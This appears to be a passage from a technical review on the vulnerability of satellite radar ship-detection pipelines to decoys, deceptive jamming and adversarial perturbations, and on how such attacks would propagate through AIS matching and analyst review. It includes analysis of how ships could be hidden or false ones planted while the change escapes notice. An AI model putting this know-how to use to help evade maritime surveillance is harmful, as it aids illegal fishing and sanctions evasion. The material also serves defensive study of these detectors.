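A decoy can match a frigate's echo while being much smaller than the ship. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the formula gives a radar cross-section of 2,000 to 3,000 m² for an ideal reflector with edges of 0.8 to 0.9 m.

Li and Chen describe two uses of decoys. Before a missile's radar seeker starts searching, the ship's crew can release several decoys so that the seeker is less likely to pick the ship. Once the seeker is tracking the ship, a nearby decoy can pull its aim towards a point between the two, and then away from the ship as the ship moves off. Neither use involves a neural network. A seeker also has to choose quickly between a few echoes, whereas an analyst has time to study a picture of the whole area.

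### A bright point is not yet a ship

At a resolution of 3 m, a ship 130 m long and 10 m wide covers about 144 resolution cells. It appears as a long, uneven shape with bright spots at the superstructure and other corners. A single reflector can return the same total echo, but concentrates it in one or two cells, so it appears as one peak, perhaps with a bright cross around it.

The difference shrinks at coarser resolutions. At 20 m, the same ship covers only about three cells, and a small boat appears as a single bright spot, much like a reflector. So a decoy that is easy to recognise in a detailed image could pass for a small vessel in a wide-area one.

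Unlike CFAR, a neural detector can learn the usual length, outline and internal pattern of a ship, so it may give an isolated point a low confidence. This depends on its training images. If they include boats only a few pixels wide, the detector learns to accept small bright blobs. If they include few buoys or other bright objects without a ship label, it gets little training in rejecting such objects. The Faster R-CNN detector trained without empty tiles, which reported more false ships than real ones, would probably also report many reflectors as ships.

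Some evidence from classifiers suggests that brightness alone is not enough. In a simulated test, Ruan and colleagues added corner reflectors to a scene with a T-72 tank. The classifier's average score for the correct label fell from 0.975 to 0.852, and the attack succeeded in 12.2% of cases. Changing the roughness of the reflectors' surfaces raised the success rate to 85.6%. However, every image contained a real tank, so the test did not show whether reflectors on empty ground could pass for a vehicle.

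*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) also proposes placing a few "false" objects near a target instead of editing pixels. As in *SAIPAS*, the arrangement is chosen for its effect on a classifier. Naval decoys are not arranged for this purpose, and calling one an adversarial example would be misleading unless someone had shown that it caused a network to make a mistake.

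Researchers could cheaply test whether a detector reports radar reflectors as ships, because satellites have already imaged many calibration reflectors. They could insert the measured echoes into image tiles of empty sea, combine them with the sea's own echo, and count the boxes the detector draws at a fixed confidence threshold. Inserting small boats of equal brightness into the same tiles would show how much the detector relies on shape.

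### False echoes over a large scene

A transmitter can add false objects to a radar image as well as bright points. In deceptive jamming, a device intercepts the radar's pulse, modifies it and sends it back, as *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) explains. If the returned signal resembles a real object's echo closely enough, the radar's processor forms an image of an object that does not exist. With enough false echoes, the image could show an entire ship or coastline.

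The difficulty is keeping the deception consistent while the satellite moves. A real object's distance from the radar changes slightly from pulse to pulse, and the processor uses this change to form the image. The false signal has to imitate the change for every point of the false scene. Otherwise the points blur or appear in the wrong place. For a large scene, this takes a great deal of computation. *A large scene deceptive jamming method for space-borne SAR* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reduces the computation by dividing the false scene into parts and doing some of the calculations in advance.

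Adding a ship this way is easier in one respect than dimming one. The attenuation patch would need a jamming signal that arrives almost exactly out of step with the ship's own echo. On open water there is little echo to match. If the water in a cell has an amplitude of 1 and the false echo an amplitude of 10, the combined power is

$$1 + 100 + 20\cos\varphi,$$

which lies between 81 and 121 for any phase difference $\varphi$. The cell is therefore bright in every case, provided that the phase changes correctly from pulse to pulse.

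A false ship also has to be plausible in its location. *Evaluation of Deceptive Jamming Effect on SAR Based on Visual Consistency* judges false targets at three levels: whether a detection method finds them, whether a recognition method identifies them as intended, and whether they fit the surrounding scene. A tanker with a perfect outline would fail at the third level if it lay across a breakwater. Most ship detectors process one tile at a time and have no chart of the coast, so an analyst or separate software usually has to make this check.

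Jamming of this kind deceives the image processor and would also deceive a human viewer. An attacker could try to add a perturbation aimed at a particular network, but *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, which studies a different type of radar, warns that adversarial changes to a jamming signal can weaken its false targets. These changes can also raise the background noise enough to set off unusual CFAR alarms, which would reveal the jamming.

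### Telling decoys from ships

Most research on recognising decoys is for missile seekers, but much of the physics also applies to radar images. Li and Chen group the established methods into those based on shape, motion and polarisation.

A radar can measure a target's shape by how the echo is spread along the line of sight. A ship returns a long series of peaks, while a few reflectors return separate spikes. In measurements at sea, a ship's echo was longer and had more peaks than the echo from an array of two inflatable reflectors. Adding reflectors reduces the difference, and both patterns change with the viewing angle.

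Motion can also help distinguish a reflector from a ship, because a reflector is light and rocks faster. In one simulation that Li and Chen review, a method based on this rocking identified more than 95% of reflectors correctly when the echo was stronger than the noise. But the method has to observe the target for some time, and strong sea clutter interferes with it. Methods that compare speeds fail if the ship tows its decoy.

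A wake in a satellite image is another clue that a bright spot is a real ship, because a drifting reflector does not leave one. The absence of a wake is weaker evidence of a decoy, since a ship at anchor does not leave one either.

Polarisation is the direction in which the electric field of a radio wave oscillates. A radar that transmits and receives both horizontal (H) and vertical (V) waves can work out how often a pulse bounced. After an odd number of bounces, the two echoes have the same sign, and after an even number they have opposite signs. If $s_{HH}$ and $s_{VV}$ are their complex amplitudes, the two kinds of echo have the powers

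$$P_{\mathrm{odd}} = \tfrac{1}{2}|s_{HH} + s_{VV}|^2, \qquad P_{\mathrm{even}} = \tfrac{1}{2}|s_{HH} - s_{VV}|^2.$$

An ideal trihedral reflector has three bounces, so $P_{\mathrm{even}}$ is zero. A ship's many two-bounce corners usually give it a large $P_{\mathrm{even}}$.

Rough seas weaken this difference because the pulse also bounces between the reflector and the waves. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Identification Method for Icosahedron Triangular Trihedral Corner Reflector and Vessels*, simulated six twenty-sided reflectors in rough water and compared them with a ship. The waves had little effect on the reflectors' echoes at a shallow viewing angle. At 15 degrees from the vertical, they made the echoes more complex, though still less so than the ship's. Satellites view the sea at angles between these two.

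Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on polarisation combined with each echo's position along the line of sight. The dataset had 518 simulated samples, 207 of them for testing. If the larger group is the arrays, the published counts imply that the test set had 53 ships and 154 reflector arrays. The arrays came in three layouts.

| Method | Accuracy | Arrays taken for ships | Ships taken for arrays |
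|---|---|---|---|
| Krogager decomposition | 77.29% | 33 of 154 | 14 of 53 |
| Polarisation zoom | 81.16% | 26 of 154 | 13 of 53 |
| Wu and colleagues | 91.30% | 9 of 154 | 9 of 53 |

Krogager decomposition splits each echo into odd-bounce, even-bounce and helical parts, while polarisation zoom varies the radar's polarisation to bring out differences. Their scores are less impressive than they look, because a method that always answered "reflectors" would be right in 74.4% of cases. The new method is clearly better, but the simulation included only one type of ship, so the network may have learned to recognise that ship instead of ships in general.

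The team also measured one inflatable reflector on a lake. Most of its echoes were odd-bounce, though a smaller share than in the simulation. The lake test had no ship for comparison.

Other simulations give similar figures. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Identification Method of Corner Reflector Array Based on Mismatched Filter*, process the echo with a deliberately wrong setting and use the resulting change to distinguish the regular structure of an array from the irregular structure of a ship. Their accuracy was 87.7% with echo and noise equally strong and only 89.6% with the echo 1,000 times as strong as the noise, so noise is not the main cause of the remaining errors. Five older methods scored between 81.8% and 87.9% with the stronger echo. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Discriminating Polarimetric Backscattering Characteristics between Chaff Jamming and Ships*, report more than 90%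 accuracy in distinguishing ships from chaff, clouds of thin metal strips that also serve as decoys.

Xia and colleagues point out that polarisation methods need a radar that measures all combinations of transmitted and received polarisation and keeps them well separated. Many wide-area images lack this information, as do the grey crops in SAR-Ship-Dataset, so a detector trained on those crops can't use polarisation. A reflector's shape also doesn't determine the polarisation of its echo on its own. Ferrer and colleagues covered one plate of a trihedral reflector with a special surface that swaps horizontal and vertical waves. They built it for calibration, but a polarisation test designed for ordinary reflectors could misclassify it.

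Decoys are also much rarer at sea than in these test sets. Among 1,000 ships and 10 decoys, a filter with the error rates that Wu and colleagues reported would remove about 9 decoys and 170 ships. An operator would do better to use the filter's score to choose which detections to check with a second image than to delete any automatically. An infrared image could help, because a ship's engines give off heat and a reflector has no engines.

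## Searching for undeclared vessels: what an attack on the detector would and would not achieve

Many vessels are missing from public tracking because they are not required to broadcast AIS, no receiver is in range, or the crew has switched off the transponder. Radar satellites can still detect them. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared Sentinel-1 images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records and found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Detection is only one stage of a search for such vessels, and the other stages can weaken an attack or amplify it. The attack studies described so far tested detectors or classifiers in isolation, so the effect of an attack on the whole search has to be inferred.

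### What the satellites cover

The team processed 753,030 Sentinel-1 images. They cover a little over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three quarters of industrial activity takes place. The images leave out most of the open ocean, so a vessel there would be missing from the data even without an attack on the detector.

Each of the two satellites repeated its track every 12 days, so together they made a pass about every 6 days until one failed in December 2021. Two newer satellites, Sentinel-1C and Sentinel-1D, took over in June 2026, and ESA's *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* (2026) gives their combined interval as 6 days. Reflectors and false echoes would enter at this stage, before any software runs, while edits to the image file would come later.

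### Coastlines and fixed objects

The next step removes land. Paolo and colleagues also discarded everything within 1 km of the shore, because rocks and inaccurate coastlines cause false detections. The system therefore misses every real ship in that strip, and false ships there have no effect on the results. A narrower strip causes other errors. In *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries*, a 250 m buffer left a pier uncovered, and the software reported it as a target.

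The public benchmark for this task shows how hard the coast is. *xView3-SAR* contains 991 full Sentinel-1 scenes with 243,018 labelled vessels and structures. Its competition scored detection by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The winning network had an F1 score of 0.77 overall but 0.53 within 2 km of the shore. If its precision and recall were equal, then even without an attack it missed 23% of all objects and 47% of those near the shore.

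Global Fishing Watch, the non-profit organisation behind much of the 2024 study, switched to a new land mask in March 2026. *Ocean-Land Mask Update in our Synthetic Aperture Radar Data Pipeline Solved* (2026) reports that the change added 2.1–2.9% to the vessel detections and removed 1.7–2.1%. An attack that hid 40% of a fleet responsible for 5% of all detections would lower the global total by 2%. Someone who watched only that total could not tell the attack from a routine software update, although the drop would stand out in the fleet's own waters.

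Paolo and colleagues also removed objects that recur at the same place in many images, to keep oil platforms and wind turbines out of the vessel counts. This filter should eventually remove a reflector moored at one spot, but it also removed ships that had been at anchor for a long time. Moving objects appear displaced in the images, so a fast car on a coastal highway can show up in the water more than a kilometre from the road. They therefore excluded the places where this could happen, which eliminated about 1% of detections.

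### Two ways to find a ship

In the 2024 study, the team searched for ships with CFAR. They set the threshold at 14 to 24 standard deviations above the local average, depending on the satellite and the period, so that the search always found about 60% of broadcasting vessels 15 to 20 m long. A neural network then took a tile of 80 by 80 pixels around each candidate and estimated the object's length and the probability that an object was present.

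This network classifies target chips and can label a chip as noise, whereas the classifiers in most attack studies could only confuse one vehicle type with another. Fooling it into labelling a real ship as noise would therefore remove that ship from the results. The network was right for 97.5% of the test chips, but no attacker had altered any of them.

A ship has to pass both stages, so the chance that the system reports it is

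$$P_{\mathrm{report}} = P_{\mathrm{CFAR}} \times P_{\mathrm{filter}}.$$

An attacker can hide a ship by making either stage fail. If CFAR finds 80% of vessels of a certain size and the filter accepts 97% of those, the system reports 78%. An attack that halves the filter's acceptance rate lowers this to 39% without affecting CFAR. An attacker who wants to plant a false ship has to get it past both stages. If CFAR flags a reflector 95% of the time and the filter accepts 30% of these candidates, the system reports the reflector as a ship 29% of the time. A faint pattern on empty water would almost never be reported, even if the filter would accept it, because CFAR would not pass it on.

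Skylight, a free monitoring platform run by the Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural detector for the whole search. Beukema, Bastani and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Satellite Imagery and AI* as a version of Faster R-CNN trained on 55,499 vessels that experts marked by hand. The detector takes both polarisations of the new image and earlier images of the same area, from which it learns to ignore objects that stay in place. They chose a neural network because telling vessels from islands and platforms required more visual detail than simpler methods could use.

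Such a detector can learn to find ships that CFAR overlooks, but only if its training labels include them. All the labels in the *xView3-SAR* training set came from an automated process that begins with CFAR. In the scenes reserved for the final test, 45% of the labels came only from human annotators. Some of these may be mistakes, but many are probably objects that the automated process missed.

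The published attacks affect the two designs differently:

| Attack | CFAR followed by a neural filter | Neural detector throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation of the whole image | Little effect on CFAR, but the filter might reject a real ship | Could hide ships or create false ones |
| Attenuation patch | Could bring a ship below the CFAR threshold | Could hide a ship or produce several false boxes |
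| Reflector or false echo | CFAR flags it, and the filter may reject it | Depends on the training images |
| Attack on a chip classifier | Applies to the filter | Has to be adapted to detection |

The evidence on attacking the all-neural design comes from studies of simpler radar detectors. These worked on a single image, and the crops in SAR-Ship-Dataset have only one brightness value per pixel. A perturbation computed for such a detector might fail against one that also compares polarisations and dates.

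Skylight's *Machine Learning Model* gives the display threshold as a confidence of 0.9. An attack that lowered a ship's confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 would therefore hide it from users, although the detector would still score it as a likely vessel. A false ship would need a confidence above 0.9 to appear. Beukema and colleagues prioritized precision over recall because their users asked for it, which makes false ships harder to plant and real ones easier to hide.

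Skylight has released its model, and the organisers of xView3 have released the five best networks from the competition. Beukema and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the models, but decided that researchers and users should be able to inspect them. A public copy may differ from the one in use. Skylight's *Release Notes* record an upgrade of the Sentinel-1 detector in June 2026, so an attack designed on an older copy would have to transfer to the new one.

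### Comparing detections with AIS

The search so far has produced a list of positions without names. To find out which ships are undeclared, the system compares the list with AIS broadcasts. A broadcast rarely coincides with the image, so Paolo and colleagues estimated where each vessel could have been at that moment, using a year of past movements by similar vessels. They then gave each possible pair of vessel and detection a score,

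$$\mathrm{score} = p\,L_{\mathrm{detect}}\,L_{\mathrm{match}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of finding the vessel at the position of the detection, $L_{\mathrm{detect}}$ is the chance that the radar search would find a vessel of that size there, and $L_{\mathrm{match}}$ reflects how well the estimated length agrees with the length in the AIS records. The procedure accepts the best pairs above a threshold. Unmatched detections are the candidates for undeclared vessels.

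If an attack hides a ship that broadcasts AIS, the ship's broadcast will have no matching detection. For small vessels, this mismatch is only a weak sign of an attack. The study's search found about 80% of vessels between 25 and 50 m long, so about 200 in 1,000 broadcasting vessels of that size would have no matching detection even without an attack. For vessels over 50 m, it would be fewer than 50 in 1,000.

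If a ship hidden from the detector does not broadcast its position, there is no record of it from that image. The usual quality checks would not reveal the attack either. Paolo and colleagues measured the detection rate on vessels that had broadcast within two minutes of the image, since only those had a known position. An attack limited to vessels that do not broadcast would not change that rate.

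An attack would also distort estimates of the number of silent vessels. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* that such vessels accounted for about 35% of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar in late 2019 and early 2020. The simplest way to correct a count for missed vessels is to divide it by the detection rate. With 100 unmatched detections and a rate of 0.8, the estimate is 125 vessels. If an attack hid 50 of those 100 vessels and the assumed rate stayed at 0.8, the estimate would fall to about 63.

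Matching radar detections to AIS records can spread a detector's error to a neighbouring ship. Suppose a broadcasting trawler and a silent one of similar length are 500 m apart. If the detector misses the broadcasting trawler, its AIS record may be matched to the silent one, which then counts as tracked. A false detection can also be matched to a real vessel's record, making that vessel appear undeclared. Sentinel-1C and 1D should reduce such mistakes, because they record AIS signals while taking the radar image. *AIS P/L on SAR satellite* (Spataro, Pavia and colleagues) gives simpler matching as the reason for this design.

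Radar detections can also expose false AIS positions. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) describes a tanker that stopped broadcasting in April 2023. Its signal returned ten days later and placed it off southern China, but satellite imagery showed that the tanker had never left its original location. If an attack had hidden the tanker from the software searching such images, the false position would have been harder to disprove.

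A false ship on open water normally has no AIS record, so it joins the list of suspected undeclared vessels. That list already contains many innocent entries. *Data Vendor Transition* (Global Fishing Watch, 2026) reports that AIS coverage in the South China Sea fell significantly when the organisation changed its AIS supplier in April 2026. More ships there would therefore have gone unmatched even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

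Many small vessels may also legally sail without a transponder. Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) address this in *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* by estimating each ship's tonnage from its type and dimensions. If an attack made a large vessel look shorter, such a system could detect the ship and still wrongly treat it as exempt from carrying a transponder. None of the attack studies described so far measured errors in length. These errors can be large even without an attack, with a typical error of 21.9 m in the 2024 study.

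### What reaches an analyst

Skylight shows its users a small crop of the image around each detection. If a faint perturbation caused the detection, the crop shows only water, and a person can dismiss it. A detection caused by a reflector is harder to dismiss because the crop shows a real bright spot. A missed ship has no crop, so human review does little against attacks that hide ships unless someone searches the rest of the scene.

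Checking every crop also takes time. Skylight reported 54,713 Sentinel-1 detections in one week of April 2025, and reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take 152 hours. Analysts can save time by starting with the unmatched detections, but these include the false ships. Since April 2025, Skylight has repeated the AIS matching every three hours, which removes vessels from the unmatched list when their broadcasts arrive late. Repeating the matching cannot separate false ships from silent ones, because neither will ever have a broadcast.

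It is unclear how many false ships such a list contains before an attack. Paolo and colleagues estimated an upper limit of 5.4 false detections per 10,000 square kilometres and concluded that at most about 2% of their detections were false. These figures are hard to reconcile. The study found about 63,300 vessels at any given moment in roughly 54 million square kilometres of sea, or 12 per 10,000 square kilometres, and 5.4 out of 12 is nearly half. One of the two figures is probably wrong, which matters to anyone trying to detect an increase in false ships caused by an attack.

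A false detection does the most harm when someone goes to look for the ship. Beukema and colleagues mention fuel spent on non-existent vessels as a reason for demanding high precision. Sentinel-1 detections reach Skylight's users about five hours after the image, and a ship moving at 10 knots covers 93 km in that time. If the patrol needs another four hours to get there, a real ship could be 167 km from where it was detected. A crew that finds nothing therefore cannot tell whether the detection was false or the ship had left.

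The delay is longer in the public dataset that continues the 2024 study, Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Detections Dataset from Sentinel-1 SAR*, where the newest detections are five days old. A false detection that old is unlikely to prompt a patrol, but it can still distort a map of fishing activity.

### The next pass

The system has several chances to detect a vessel that stays in the same waters. Suppose a silent 40 m fishing vessel spends a month in an area with a pass every six days, for five passes in total. If the system normally detects it on 80% of passes and an attack hides it on half of those, the attack raises the chance of a miss on any one pass from $0.2$ to $q = 0.6$.

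If the misses are independent, the chance that the vessel escapes detection on all $n$ passes is $q^n$. If the system misses the vessel either on every pass or on none, the chance remains $q$ however many passes there are. A simple model for cases in between is

$$P_{\mathrm{all\ missed}} = c\,q + (1-c)\,q^n,$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two passes.

| Passes | No attack, independent | Attack, independent | Attack, $c = 0.5$ | Attack, $c = 1$ |
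|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Under this attack, the system misses the vessel on 60% of passes. Over ten passes, it would almost certainly detect the vessel at least once if the misses were independent, but if the same conditions decided every outcome, the vessel would have a 60% chance of escaping all ten. Correlation between misses doesn't affect a map of average activity, because with 100 such vessels the system would report an average of 40 per pass, instead of 80 without the attack, however correlated the misses were. After five passes, though, it would have detected 92 of the vessels at least once if the misses were independent, 66 with $c = 0.5$, and only 40 with full correlation.

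The true correlation is unknown, because the attack studies did not test the same ship on successive satellite passes. Changes in the ship's heading, the sea state and the speckle between passes should make the outcomes more independent, but any permanent change to the ship remains and the detector's weights stay the same until the next update, which should make the outcomes more alike. An attacker with lasting access to the image files could compute a new perturbation for every pass, and the misses would then depend mainly on whether the attacker kept that access.

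Detections from several passes also don't amount to a track, because a radar detection doesn't identify the vessel. Two unmatched detections six days apart could be the same vessel or two different ones. More passes also give an attacker more chances to plant a false ship. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83%.

Other sensors can break the correlation between misses, because a change designed for radar need not affect them. Skylight also searches optical images from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, as well as night-time images in which ships' lights are visible. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, and the night-time sensor finds only vessels with their lights on. Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*, reports that the shipping data company Kpler will use daily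 Airbus satellite imagery to look for vessels that have disappeared from conventional tracking. If such sources together had a 50% chance, independent of the radar, of finding the fishing vessel during the month, the chance that it escaped notice would fall from 60% to 30%, even if the radar misses were fully correlated.
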